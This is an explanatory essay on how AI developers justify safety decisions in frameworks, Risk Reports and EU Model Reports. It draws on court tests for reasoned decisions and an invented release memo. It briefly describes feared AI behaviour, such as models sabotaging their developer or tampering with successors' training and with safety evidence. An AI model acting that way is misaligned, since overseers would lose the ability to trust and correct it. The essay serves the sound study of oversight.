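# What makes a written justification for an AI safety decision adequate

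## What the written reasons are, and three ways they can fail

A written justification for an AI safety decision is a document or set of documents in which an AI developer explains why it judges the risk from a model to be acceptable. The developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The risks are severe. A model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, sabotage the company that runs it, or speed up AI research so much that safeguards fall behind. Nobody can measure these risks directly before the harm occurs, so a developer that goes ahead relies on an argument, which it increasingly publishes or files with a regulator.

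A safety decision here means a developer's choice to train, use internally, release, restrict or pause a model in light of its risks. Many of these choices depend on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards.

### Which decisions need reasons

Release is the familiar case, because it puts a model in front of people the developer does not know. Internal use comes earlier and attracts less notice. Staff may use a new model for code and experiments well before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that models used heavily inside an AI company could have the opportunity to tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence staff rely on to assess safety. The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could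 pose such risks, or risks from automated research, well beyond those of any model it has already analysed in public.

A decision to hold back also needs reasons, because outsiders will otherwise guess at them. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model until January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company had raised its standard for starting training, and it needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) and to improve the model's alignment with human values. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles for legislation. According to Mathur, the proposal would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model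 or use it internally.

### The documents that carry the reasons

The standing document is the safety framework, a developer's general policy for assessing and managing severe risks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted a similar policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the resulting policy is public.

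A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the model's tests and safeguards. The developer's staff write it, the developer itself approves it, and customers, researchers and journalists read it.

Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskier internal ones. Williams and Freund think the report improves on a system card by adding an assessment of overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. In-house specialists draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees receive the full text, while the public gets a redacted version. Approval moves up to the board and the Trust when the case leans heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers'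 models already pose.

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI write and approve a Model Report for each model with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers. A regulator, the EU AI Office, reads the report.

A safety case, a term from safety engineering, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The developer writes it, specialist reviewers read it, and the executive or regulator who must accept the risk approves or rejects it. The term describes a form of argument, so a Risk Report can contain a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this in its treatment of misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is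 very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes it used, and its assessment of the models' alignment.

The last kind is the internal memo, which staff write for the executives who will approve or refuse the decision. Few others read it, and it can be franker than anything the company publishes. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) mentions an internal Capability Report from the policy's first year, which noted that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

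### Verdict, basis, link and decision record

A reader can look for the same four parts in any written justification. The release memo below is invented, as are the company and the model.

> Heron 2 does not cross our threshold for helping untrained people make biological weapons, and we will release it on 3 March. It scored 41% on our test of laboratory troubleshooting, where doctoral students in virology average 60%. Two outside biologists spent four days trying to get a usable protocol out of it and failed. Untrained people mostly fail at troubleshooting, so a model this weak at it cannot help them much. The head of safety approved the release on 27 February after a meeting of six. One engineer objected that nobody had tested the model with web search on. The head of safety accepted the gap because the product will ship without web search.

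The verdict is the conclusion, here that Heron 2 does not cross the threshold. The basis is the evidence and assumptions offered for the verdict, here the test score, the students' average, the biologists' four days, and the assumption that the product will have no web search.

The link is the reasoning meant to connect the basis to the verdict. In this memo it is a single sentence, the one about troubleshooting. It is weak because an untrained person knows far less than a doctoral student, so a model that falls short of the students might still teach that person a good deal. This problem would remain even if every figure in the memo were accurate.

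The decision record is an account of who made the decision, when, on what material and against what objections. The memo's last three sentences are one such record. In practice, a developer may split the four parts across several documents, with the test results in a system card, the reasoning in a Risk Report and the objections in an internal memo. Someone who reads only one of them may not realize that parts are missing.

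### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions to ask about a decision: whether it was right, whether the company made it soundly, and whether the written reasons support it. People confuse them, usually by treating a good outcome as proof of good reasons. Heron 2 can illustrate how the answers differ.

Suppose the company repairs the weak link by running a trial in which untrained people using Heron 2 do no better at laboratory tasks than people with an ordinary search engine. Staff debate the result, answer the objections and write everything down. Three months after release, someone discovers a prompting method that no specialist had foreseen, and it makes Heron 2 highly effective for teaching people to make weapons. The decision was wrong, but the company made it soundly and the memo supported it, because good evidence can make a conclusion likely without making it certain.

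Suppose that Heron 2 is harmless and the trial shows it, but the chief executive had promised investors in January that the model would be released in March, and would have released it whatever the trial found. The decision was right and the written evidence supports it. But these are after-the-fact reasons, written for a decision the company had already made on other grounds, and the same procedure would have released a dangerous model. A reader who checked only the verdict, the basis and the link would miss this fault, which would appear only in an honest decision record.

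In another version, the safety team studies the trial carefully and decides correctly, but the trial is confidential, so the memo leaves it out and cites only the troubleshooting score. The decision is sound, but the published reasons do not support it. In a similar real case, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with a verdict in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

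Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged messages with its models for eleven months with the bioweapon filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the total at about 133 million exchanges. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, though the risk still did not rise above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A February reader could have followed the reasoning from safeguards to verdict but could not have known that one group of users was working without the filters. The failure was in the basis for the verdict, and behind that in how the company checked that its own safeguards were running. The discovery does not settle whether it was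 wrong to keep the models in use.

### From preset levels to argued cases

More now depends on the quality of these arguments. Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments: if a model reached a stated level of ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under this scheme, written reasons had a fairly limited purpose, which was to show whether a model had reached the stated level of ability and that the required safeguards existed.

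The thresholds proved hard to apply. By October 2024 Anthropic had replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. By February 2026 it was struggling to make that case. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like.

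Biological risk was no easier to assess. Anthropic explained when it announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Williams and Freund report that the old scheme also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

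Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. For people who write or judge safety reasons, the larger change is that Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument", where the policy once set out safety levels. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic suggests measures that such an argument will probably need, but does not fix them in advance because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

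Anthropic recommends the strong argument to the whole industry, but holds itself to that standard outright only if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it commits to matching their overall risk reduction. It must publish Risk Reports, with its reasoning, regardless. But Williams and Freund note that the company gave up an earlier commitment to write an affirmative case once its models could automate entry-level research. More now depends on the argument than before, although the obligation to produce a strong one has loosened in some respects.

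Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. In thezvi's view, set out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a policy that relies on flexibility and strong arguments, and that the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust. Williams and Freund, who came to see the change more favourably, still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The complaint has force because an outsider with access can check whether a listed safeguard exists without sharing much of the company's outlook, whereas judging an argument takes expertise and a view of what counts as enough. But the old levels had already come to depend on contestable judgments about where a model stood, and a written argument at least gives critics reasoning they can challenge.

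Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation, with auditors or standards bodies filling that role until such regulation exists.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing,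 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. The answer therefore depends on whether the question concerns one model or the company's research as a whole.

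## Is a logical link between verdict and evidence enough?

The least a reader could ask of a written justification is a logical link between verdict and evidence, meaning that the evidence, if true, gives a sensible reason for the verdict. A stricter reader would also want answers to objections, a discussion of the alternatives, and some assurance that the stated reason was the actual reason for the decision.

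Courts have worked on this problem for decades because they regularly review decisions by specialists without being allowed to substitute their own judgment. Their rulings contain at least five tests for written reasons. These tests apply to public bodies such as government agencies, tribunals and planning inspectors. Because they don't bind a private company that decides to release an AI model, they serve here only as examples of what a reader might demand.

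The Heron 2 memo from the previous section is a convenient test case for them. Its verdict on biological weapons was based on a troubleshooting score and two biologists' failed attempts, and the memo included a response to one engineer's objection about web search.

### Connecting the facts to the choice

The least demanding test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962), requires a decision-maker to state a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". In 1956 a union in dispute with small Nebraska trucking firms got many of the larger carriers to stop exchanging freight with them. The small firms set up a company and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal transport regulator, for authority to run the long-distance routes themselves. The commission granted part of the request. It could instead have ordered the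 large carriers to stop refusing the freight, but it never explained why it preferred a new competitor, saying only that the existence of other remedies did not alter the situation. The court accepted all the commission's findings about the disruption but set the order aside because the commission had not connected those findings to its choice.

The best-known application is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in crash protection that works without any action by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the programme, expected airbags in 60% of new cars. But by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and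 leave them off. NHTSA decided it could no longer count on a safety benefit that would justify a cost of about $1 billion, and it cancelled the whole requirement.

All nine justices found the same flaw in this reasoning. If detachable belts would not work, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective. Its explanation never mentioned that option. The industry's lawyers suggested reasons against airbags in court, but the justices would consider only reasons the agency itself had given. They did not expect an agency to examine every conceivable policy, but they held that NHTSA had to address airbags because the rule it was scrapping already allowed them as one of two ways to comply.

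The ruling obliged the government only to reconsider its decision and explain it, not to restore the requirement. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation did restore it, requiring automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986.

The justices split five to four over the seatbelts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars with automatic belts had a device that prevented them from starting with the belts undone, and because their buyers were not typical. The court left that judgment to the agency. But the majority faulted NHTSA for overlooking that an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working by itself, while a driver has to fasten a manual one on every trip. The four dissenters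 considered the agency's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model".

The Heron 2 memo is a borderline case on this test. A reader can follow its reasoning from the troubleshooting score to the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can make out the agency's reasoning. But the weak comparison with doctoral students resembles the mistake about the belts, and reasonable judges might again disagree about whether the flaw is serious enough to matter.

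An ignored alternative would be easier to spot. Suppose the company's safety framework already lets it limit a model's release to vetted laboratories when the biological risk is unclear, but the memo doesn't mention this option. The memo then fails for the same reason as the airbag decision, and a reader can see this without knowing any biology. A critic would have a weaker case for saying the company should have considered rebuilding Heron 2 without any biology in its training data, unless the company had already treated that as a realistic choice.

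### Answering the main disputed points

A memo can connect its facts to its conclusion and still fail to address what people were arguing about. English planning law deals with this directly. The leading statement is in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Mrs Porter, a Romany woman of 62, had lived since 1985 in breach of planning rules on land she owned in the green belt, the protected countryside around towns. An inspector let her keep her mobile home there because he found "very special circumstances" in her serious ill health, the lack of any other site for her, and her status as a gipsy. The Court of Appeal overturned the inspector's decision and called for "a much fuller analysis", but the Lords restored it.

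Lord Brown's leading opinion drew together the earlier cases. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief, and need not mention every relevant consideration. A challenger must show that the inadequacy of the reasons did them real harm. The inspector had made a value judgment, weighing one woman's hardship against damage to the countryside. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

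The Heron 2 memo answers the engineer's objection in one sentence. The answer's length isn't a fault, but its adequacy depends on how people can access the model, which the memo doesn't say. If they can access it only through the company's own app, the app's lack of web search answers the objection. If business customers can connect Heron 2 to their own search tool, the main dispute is still open. One more sentence about access would have shown whether the objection was resolved.

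The Lords also wanted the losing side to be able to tell how the decision-maker's approach might affect later applications. A critic of Heron 2 knows that a score of 41% was acceptable but cannot tell from the memo whether 55% would have been.

Planning inspectors can be brief partly because they write for people who already know the arguments. In Mrs Porter's case there had been a public inquiry, with medical reports in evidence. No such inquiry precedes the release of an AI model, so the company decides which disputes to describe and can choose the ones it finds easy to answer. A developer that wants to give short reasons would therefore need a substitute for the inquiry, such as a list of the objections that staff and outside testers raised, compiled by someone other than the memo's author.

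### Responding to the arguments and the stakes

Canadian courts have gone further. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. An official cancelled his certificate of citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The court ruled that she could not reasonably apply the exception to someone whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities, and used the case to restate how judges should review official decisions in general.

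The judges start from the reasons the decision-maker gave. The majority wrote that the decision-maker must actually justify the outcome to the people it affects, and that a "justifiable" outcome is not enough. It cited an earlier case in which the court had set aside a decision because its reasoning was unreasonable, even though the outcome may have been reasonable. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

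The Supreme Court of Canada listed several faults that a reader can look for in written reasons. The reasons may be circular, or depend on a false dilemma, an unfounded generalisation or an absurd premise. The decision-maker may have fundamentally misunderstood the evidence. Another common fault is to repeat the wording of the law, summarise the arguments and then announce a conclusion. An AI company would make the same mistake if it quoted its capability threshold, listed its test scores and declared that the model had not crossed the threshold.

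Officials must also deal seriously with the central arguments put to them. They do not have to answer every point, which the majority thought would paralyse them. But if they fail to deal seriously with a key argument, a court may doubt that they paid attention to the case. When a justification leaves something out, the judges ask whether the omission makes them lose confidence in the result.

The stakes of the decision also matter. In *Mason*, a later immigration case, the question was whether two people might face deportation. *Reasons where it begins and ends*, a commentary by the law firm WeirFoulds, explains that the tribunal addressed various other points but neglected two key arguments. Its reasons also had to show that it had considered the consequences of its decision, and that the facts and the law justified those consequences.

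Suppose one of the two biologists who tested Heron 2 told the company that four days was too short, and that the model had correctly identified why one of her experiments failed. The memo records only that the biologists did not obtain a usable protocol. This is true, and it might satisfy a reader who looked only for a rational connection. It would not satisfy the Canadian judges, because the biologist's report bears directly on whether the model is weak at troubleshooting. The memo also omits what could happen if the verdict is wrong. The head of safety "accepted the gap" over web search, but the reader cannot tell whether this person considered how many people might die, or why the benefits of a March release were worth the remaining risk.

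### Giving the real reason

A memo could pass all of these tests and still misstate the reason for the decision. The leading American case on this problem is *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

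The court found that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. He was entitled to weigh the value of citizenship data against the risk that fewer households would respond. But internal documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department's request came largely from that search. The court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back. The government dropped the question soon afterwards.

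In its ruling, the court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, and that this alone does not invalidate a decision. The chief executive fails the test because he would have released Heron 2 in March whatever the safety trial found. If he had merely hoped for a March release, and would have waited had the trial gone badly, the company could honestly cite the trial as its reason. But the company could have written the same memo, word for word, in either case.

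Readers outside the company therefore cannot apply this test to the published document. They would need emails, meeting notes or witnesses, and in the census case the challengers obtained some of this material only because a trial judge let them go beyond the government's official file. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of future decisions would have an incentive to construct stories about hidden motives. The warning applies to AI companies too, since almost any release has a commercial motive that a critic could call the real one. The useful evidence is limited to signs that the company settled the outcome first and then looked for a safety argument.

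### Admitting a change of position

Reasons can also mislead if they leave out what the same decision-maker said before. In 1978, NHTSA approved a seatbelt that could not be detached but had an emergency release, and it was satisfied that people could get out easily. Three years later it rejected belts of this general kind, partly because people might fear being trapped. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the agency could change its mind but required it to explain why. Under *Vavilov*, Canadian law similarly requires an official who departs from a long-standing practice to explain why.

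*FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2009, settled how much American agencies must explain when they change a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single unplanned swear word on live television. It openly changed that policy and applied the new rule to two awards shows. The court upheld the change, again by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that those reasons are better than the old ones. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

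Suppose that when the company released Heron 1, it promised never to release a successor without a trial on untrained people. The Heron 2 memo relies on the troubleshooting score and does not mention the promise, so it is inadequate. The company could have written that such trials take nine months, that the troubleshooting score had closely matched the results of its earlier trials, and that it would now rely on the score alone. This would probably be enough, unless the company had previously dismissed the score as a poor guide or a government had bought the model because of the promise.

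The test is useful because anyone with the old documents can apply it. It is also lenient, since a company that relaxes its standards every few months can pass each time if it admits the change and offers a respectable reason. Anthropic announced its February 2026 rewrite and argued for the main changes in public, so it would probably pass on those changes. The complaint that the new policy ultimately rests on trust is about the company's choice of policy, which *Fox* largely leaves to the decision-maker.

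### The case for asking only for a link

Requiring only a logical link between verdict and evidence has some advantages over more demanding tests. The first is that the justification takes less work to write and check. A small team can write a one-page memo in an afternoon, and a reader can check whether its conclusion follows from its facts without repeating the experiments.

Requiring only a logical link also leaves the judgment to the people who know most. American courts have long insisted that they may not replace an agency's judgment with their own. In *Bowman* (1974, reprinted by Justia), the Supreme Court called for a "searching and careful" look at the facts but kept the final standard of review narrow. A reader of the Heron 2 memo who has never worked in a laboratory should probably hesitate before deciding how much weight to give a troubleshooting score.

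Stricter tests are harder to apply consistently. The airbag justices agreed unanimously that NHTSA had ignored an option but split five to four over how well it had reasoned about seatbelts. In the twenty or so years before Mrs Porter's case, the House of Lords considered the adequacy of planning reasons three times. Each time, the first judge had accepted the reasons, the Court of Appeal had found them inadequate, and the Lords accepted them. In the Canadian case *Pepa*, a tribunal refused to hear a woman's appeal against a removal order after her permanent resident visa had expired. Two courts found the refusal reasonable, but in 2025 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two and set it aside for lack of justification, according to Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025). If experienced judges differ this much, an AI company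 can hardly predict which of its explanations a reviewer will accept.

Reviewers may also end up grading the writing. Lord Bridge warned in an earlier planning case that "excessive legalism" could test officials' skill in draftsmanship instead of the substance of their reasoning. Two of the nine judges in *Vavilov* thought the majority had left judges too much room to substitute their own decisions for those of experts, according to *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff. The two judges also accused the majority of reviving an old "search for errors" (quoted in Paul Daly, *One Year of Vavilov*). A large AI company could respond to such a search by hiring people who are good at writing defensible documents, which would not make its models any safer.

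### What a link lets through

A logical link is most obviously not enough when a company selects which evidence to report. Suppose it ran three tests on Heron 2, and in two of them untrained people did much better with the model than without it. The memo reports only the third test. The verdict could follow logically from that result, and a reader checking the reasoning would not discover the other two.

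American judges have some protection against this. Under *State Farm*, an agency may not offer an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, and Congress had required NHTSA to compile a record of its proceedings and submit it to the court, so the justices could compare the explanation with the record. Readers of an AI company's published reasons usually have no such record. When they check only whether the document is internally consistent, they apply a weaker test than the weakest one the courts use.

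Objections can disappear in the same way. The memo could omit the engineer's point about web search and still link the troubleshooting score to the verdict. A pretext may also link the evidence to the verdict very well, since someone who composes a reason to fit a decision can make sure that it fits. Courts distrust reasons added later partly because of the concern, mentioned in Daly's *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, that officials who could repair their reasons afterwards might decide less rigorously.

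Writing fuller reasons can also improve a decision before anyone outside reads them. The Supreme Court of Canada observed that people who draft reasons with care may notice gaps in their own thinking. If the head of safety had to write down why a model weaker than a doctoral student could not help a beginner, they might struggle to give a reason.

Most of the arguments for requiring only a logical link are arguments for restraint by reviewers. They give an outsider good reason not to reweigh every test result, but they give the company much weaker reason to leave the results out. The *Vavilov* majority told judges not to reassess the evidence or go on a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", but still required officials to engage with the central arguments. A reviewer of Heron 2 could likewise defer to the company on how much weight to give the biologist's report, while insisting that the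 memo mention it. This doesn't resolve the objection about inconsistency, because people will still disagree about which arguments are central. But the alternative is to let the company decide that privately.

### Should the demand rise with the stakes?

A common compromise is to require a fuller justification as the possible harm becomes more severe, harder to reverse or more uncertain. A logical link between verdict and evidence alone might then be enough for a company to release a minor update, but it would need a full argument to release a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

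Courts have been reluctant to say that more important decisions require better reasons. Lord Bridge "emphatically" rejected that view for planning decisions, and in Mrs Porter's case the House of Lords suggested that the Court of Appeal might have made this mistake out of concern for the green belt. *Vavilov* treats reasonableness as a single standard and does not tighten the scrutiny for important cases. In *State Farm*, the justices criticised the lower court for intensifying its review on the grounds that Congress was, in its view, especially committed to automatic protection.

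Yet the same courts expect more explanation in some cases than in others. Lord Bridge said the amount of detail depended entirely on the nature of the issues. The Canadian judges wanted reasons that reflected the threat of deportation. In *Burlington*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered it unwise to choose the sweeping remedy over the narrower one without "a compelling justification". These positions are compatible if the quality of reasoning stays the same while the number of things to explain grows. An important decision tends to have more serious objections to answer and more alternatives worth considering. This version of the compromise is better for AI companies because it does not imply that sloppy logic is acceptable in small matters.

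The most natural measure of how much explanation a verdict needs is severity, meaning the harm that would follow if the verdict were wrong. A company can easily go by how dangerous it believes its model to be instead, and then a wrong verdict of "low risk" excuses it from the work that might have exposed the mistake. The makers of Heron 2 were asking whether it could help people build biological weapons, so they should have given a full answer, whatever they concluded.

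Whether a release can be reversed affects whether the company can safely wait to learn more. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an agency should generally justify acting before it looks for more evidence. How strongly this point applies depends on the form of release. If Heron 2 runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it when a problem appears, so a plan to monitor its use partly justifies releasing it early. But withdrawal cannot undo what a user has already learned about making a weapon. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the company needs a good reason not to finish the trial on untrained people first.

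A pause looks different on this measure because the company can usually end it. *State Farm* gives only limited support for treating a pause differently. The justices held that the direction of an agency's change does not alter the standard of review, but they said that removing a rule might be easier to justify because it may impose fewer costs. A company that pauses should therefore still give a coherent and honest reason. It will usually have fewer dangers to rule out, unless the pause takes away something important, such as a security tool that hospitals depend on.

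Doubt is the hardest of the three to use. The justices in *State Farm* accepted that serious uncertainty can be a good ground for a decision, provided that the agency explains the evidence it has. They did not let NHTSA merely recite "substantial uncertainty". A company that releases a model because nobody has proved it dangerous should have to give the same kind of explanation. But if every admission of doubt increases the amount a company has to write, its staff will learn to sound confident. The amount of explanation required should therefore depend on how much doubt a competent outsider would have on the same evidence, whether or not the author admits any. The outsider has to see that evidence, including the results the company would prefer to omit.

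Every justification, however small the decision, should state the real reason, mention any change in the company's position, and link the facts to the verdict. The first two take little effort, and a false reason is no more useful for a small decision than for a large one. Beyond this minimum, the work can grow with the possible harm. For an update that only makes Heron 2 answer faster, one honest paragraph would be enough, with a test to confirm that nothing else had changed. To publish the model's weights, the company would have to explain why a beginner gains nothing from a model that performs worse than a doctoral student, what happens when someone connects it to a search engine, why release to vetted laboratories would not be enough, and why publication could not wait for the trial.

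## What current rules and company policies require the reasons to say

An AI developer has to satisfy European rules, American state laws and its own published promises, rather than these courts' tests. Some of the texts require it to argue that a model is safe enough, while others require it only to report what it tested and concluded.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts, explains how they can do so. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers written reasons. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies,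 notes that Meta declined to sign and must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Under the measure headed "Reasons for proceeding", the company must provide "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including its safety margins. It must name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders such as governments influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

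The Code requires a company to set its standard for acceptable risk in advance. Its safety framework must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one above what the model can do. The framework must also explain why using the tiers as the company proposes will keep the risk acceptable. A signatory must therefore justify both its tiers and its claim about where the model falls among them. Suppose the makers of Heron 2 had set a tier at 60%, the doctoral students' average. The memo could then show correctly that 41% falls short, but the argument for using doctoral students as the comparison would belong in the framework, where someone who read only the Model Report might never see it.

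The Code doesn't fix the size of the safety margin, but the margin has to allow for several kinds of error. The model may improve after the assessment, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past, and users may get around the safeguards. Heron 2 scored 19 points below the students, so its makers would have to explain why 19 points was enough to cover a better prompting method or a later upgrade.

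The requirements for evidence are much more specific. In its Model Report, the company must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with human performance. It must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability, and state the limitations of its safeguards. The hypothetical company in the previous section, which ran three trials on Heron 2 and reported only the favourable one, would breach the Code even though its memo could pass a test of logical connection.

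The AI Office may receive the reasons before this evidence. If it believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must submit an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. This makes it harder for a company to release a model first and justify the release afterwards, though the AI Office could have the company's argument for three weeks before it sees the supporting data.

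The Code leaves a larger gap before release. It lets a signatory develop or use a model only if the signatory judges the risk acceptable, but it doesn't require a Model Report to the AI Office until the model goes on the market. A company can therefore keep a powerful model for its own researchers without giving the office this report. A company that decides to hold a model back doesn't owe one either, so outsiders may never learn whether a danger or a business problem caused the delay.

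Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that nobody compels developers to disclose, as decisions, their positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. This seems too strong for the meaning of "safe", because signatories to the Code must justify their criteria for acceptable risk. Her argument is more persuasive on when to stop testing. The makers of Heron 2 would have to report how much access they gave the two outside biologists, and four days would look short, since Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends at least twenty business days for evaluators. But the measure on reasons for proceeding does not specifically require the company to explain why it stopped at four. Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but the AI Office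 sees these only if it asks.

### Detail in proportion to the risk

The Code's opening principles state that the level of detail in documentation and reporting "should be proportionate to the systemic risks". This resembles the previous section's compromise, in which the amount of explanation grows with the possible harm. But EU law defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, and the company is usually still trying to establish the probability. If the makers of Heron 2 believe it almost certainly cannot help anyone build a weapon, they could claim that a short report is proportionate, but a short report is less likely to reveal that they are wrong.

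Other parts of the Code limit this circularity. Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Under the Code's principles, companies will often need to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The most sensible reading is that a company may write less if it has ruled out a danger, but not if it merely considers the danger unlikely.

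A company can earn that right by comparing the new model with an older one. Under the Code, the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, it scores no more than immaterially higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests that the danger has materially grown. The company must justify the comparison in the Model Report, but it is exempt from some other duties, such as engaging outside evaluators. A version of Heron 2 that only answers faster would probably qualify if the company had already assessed the original properly.

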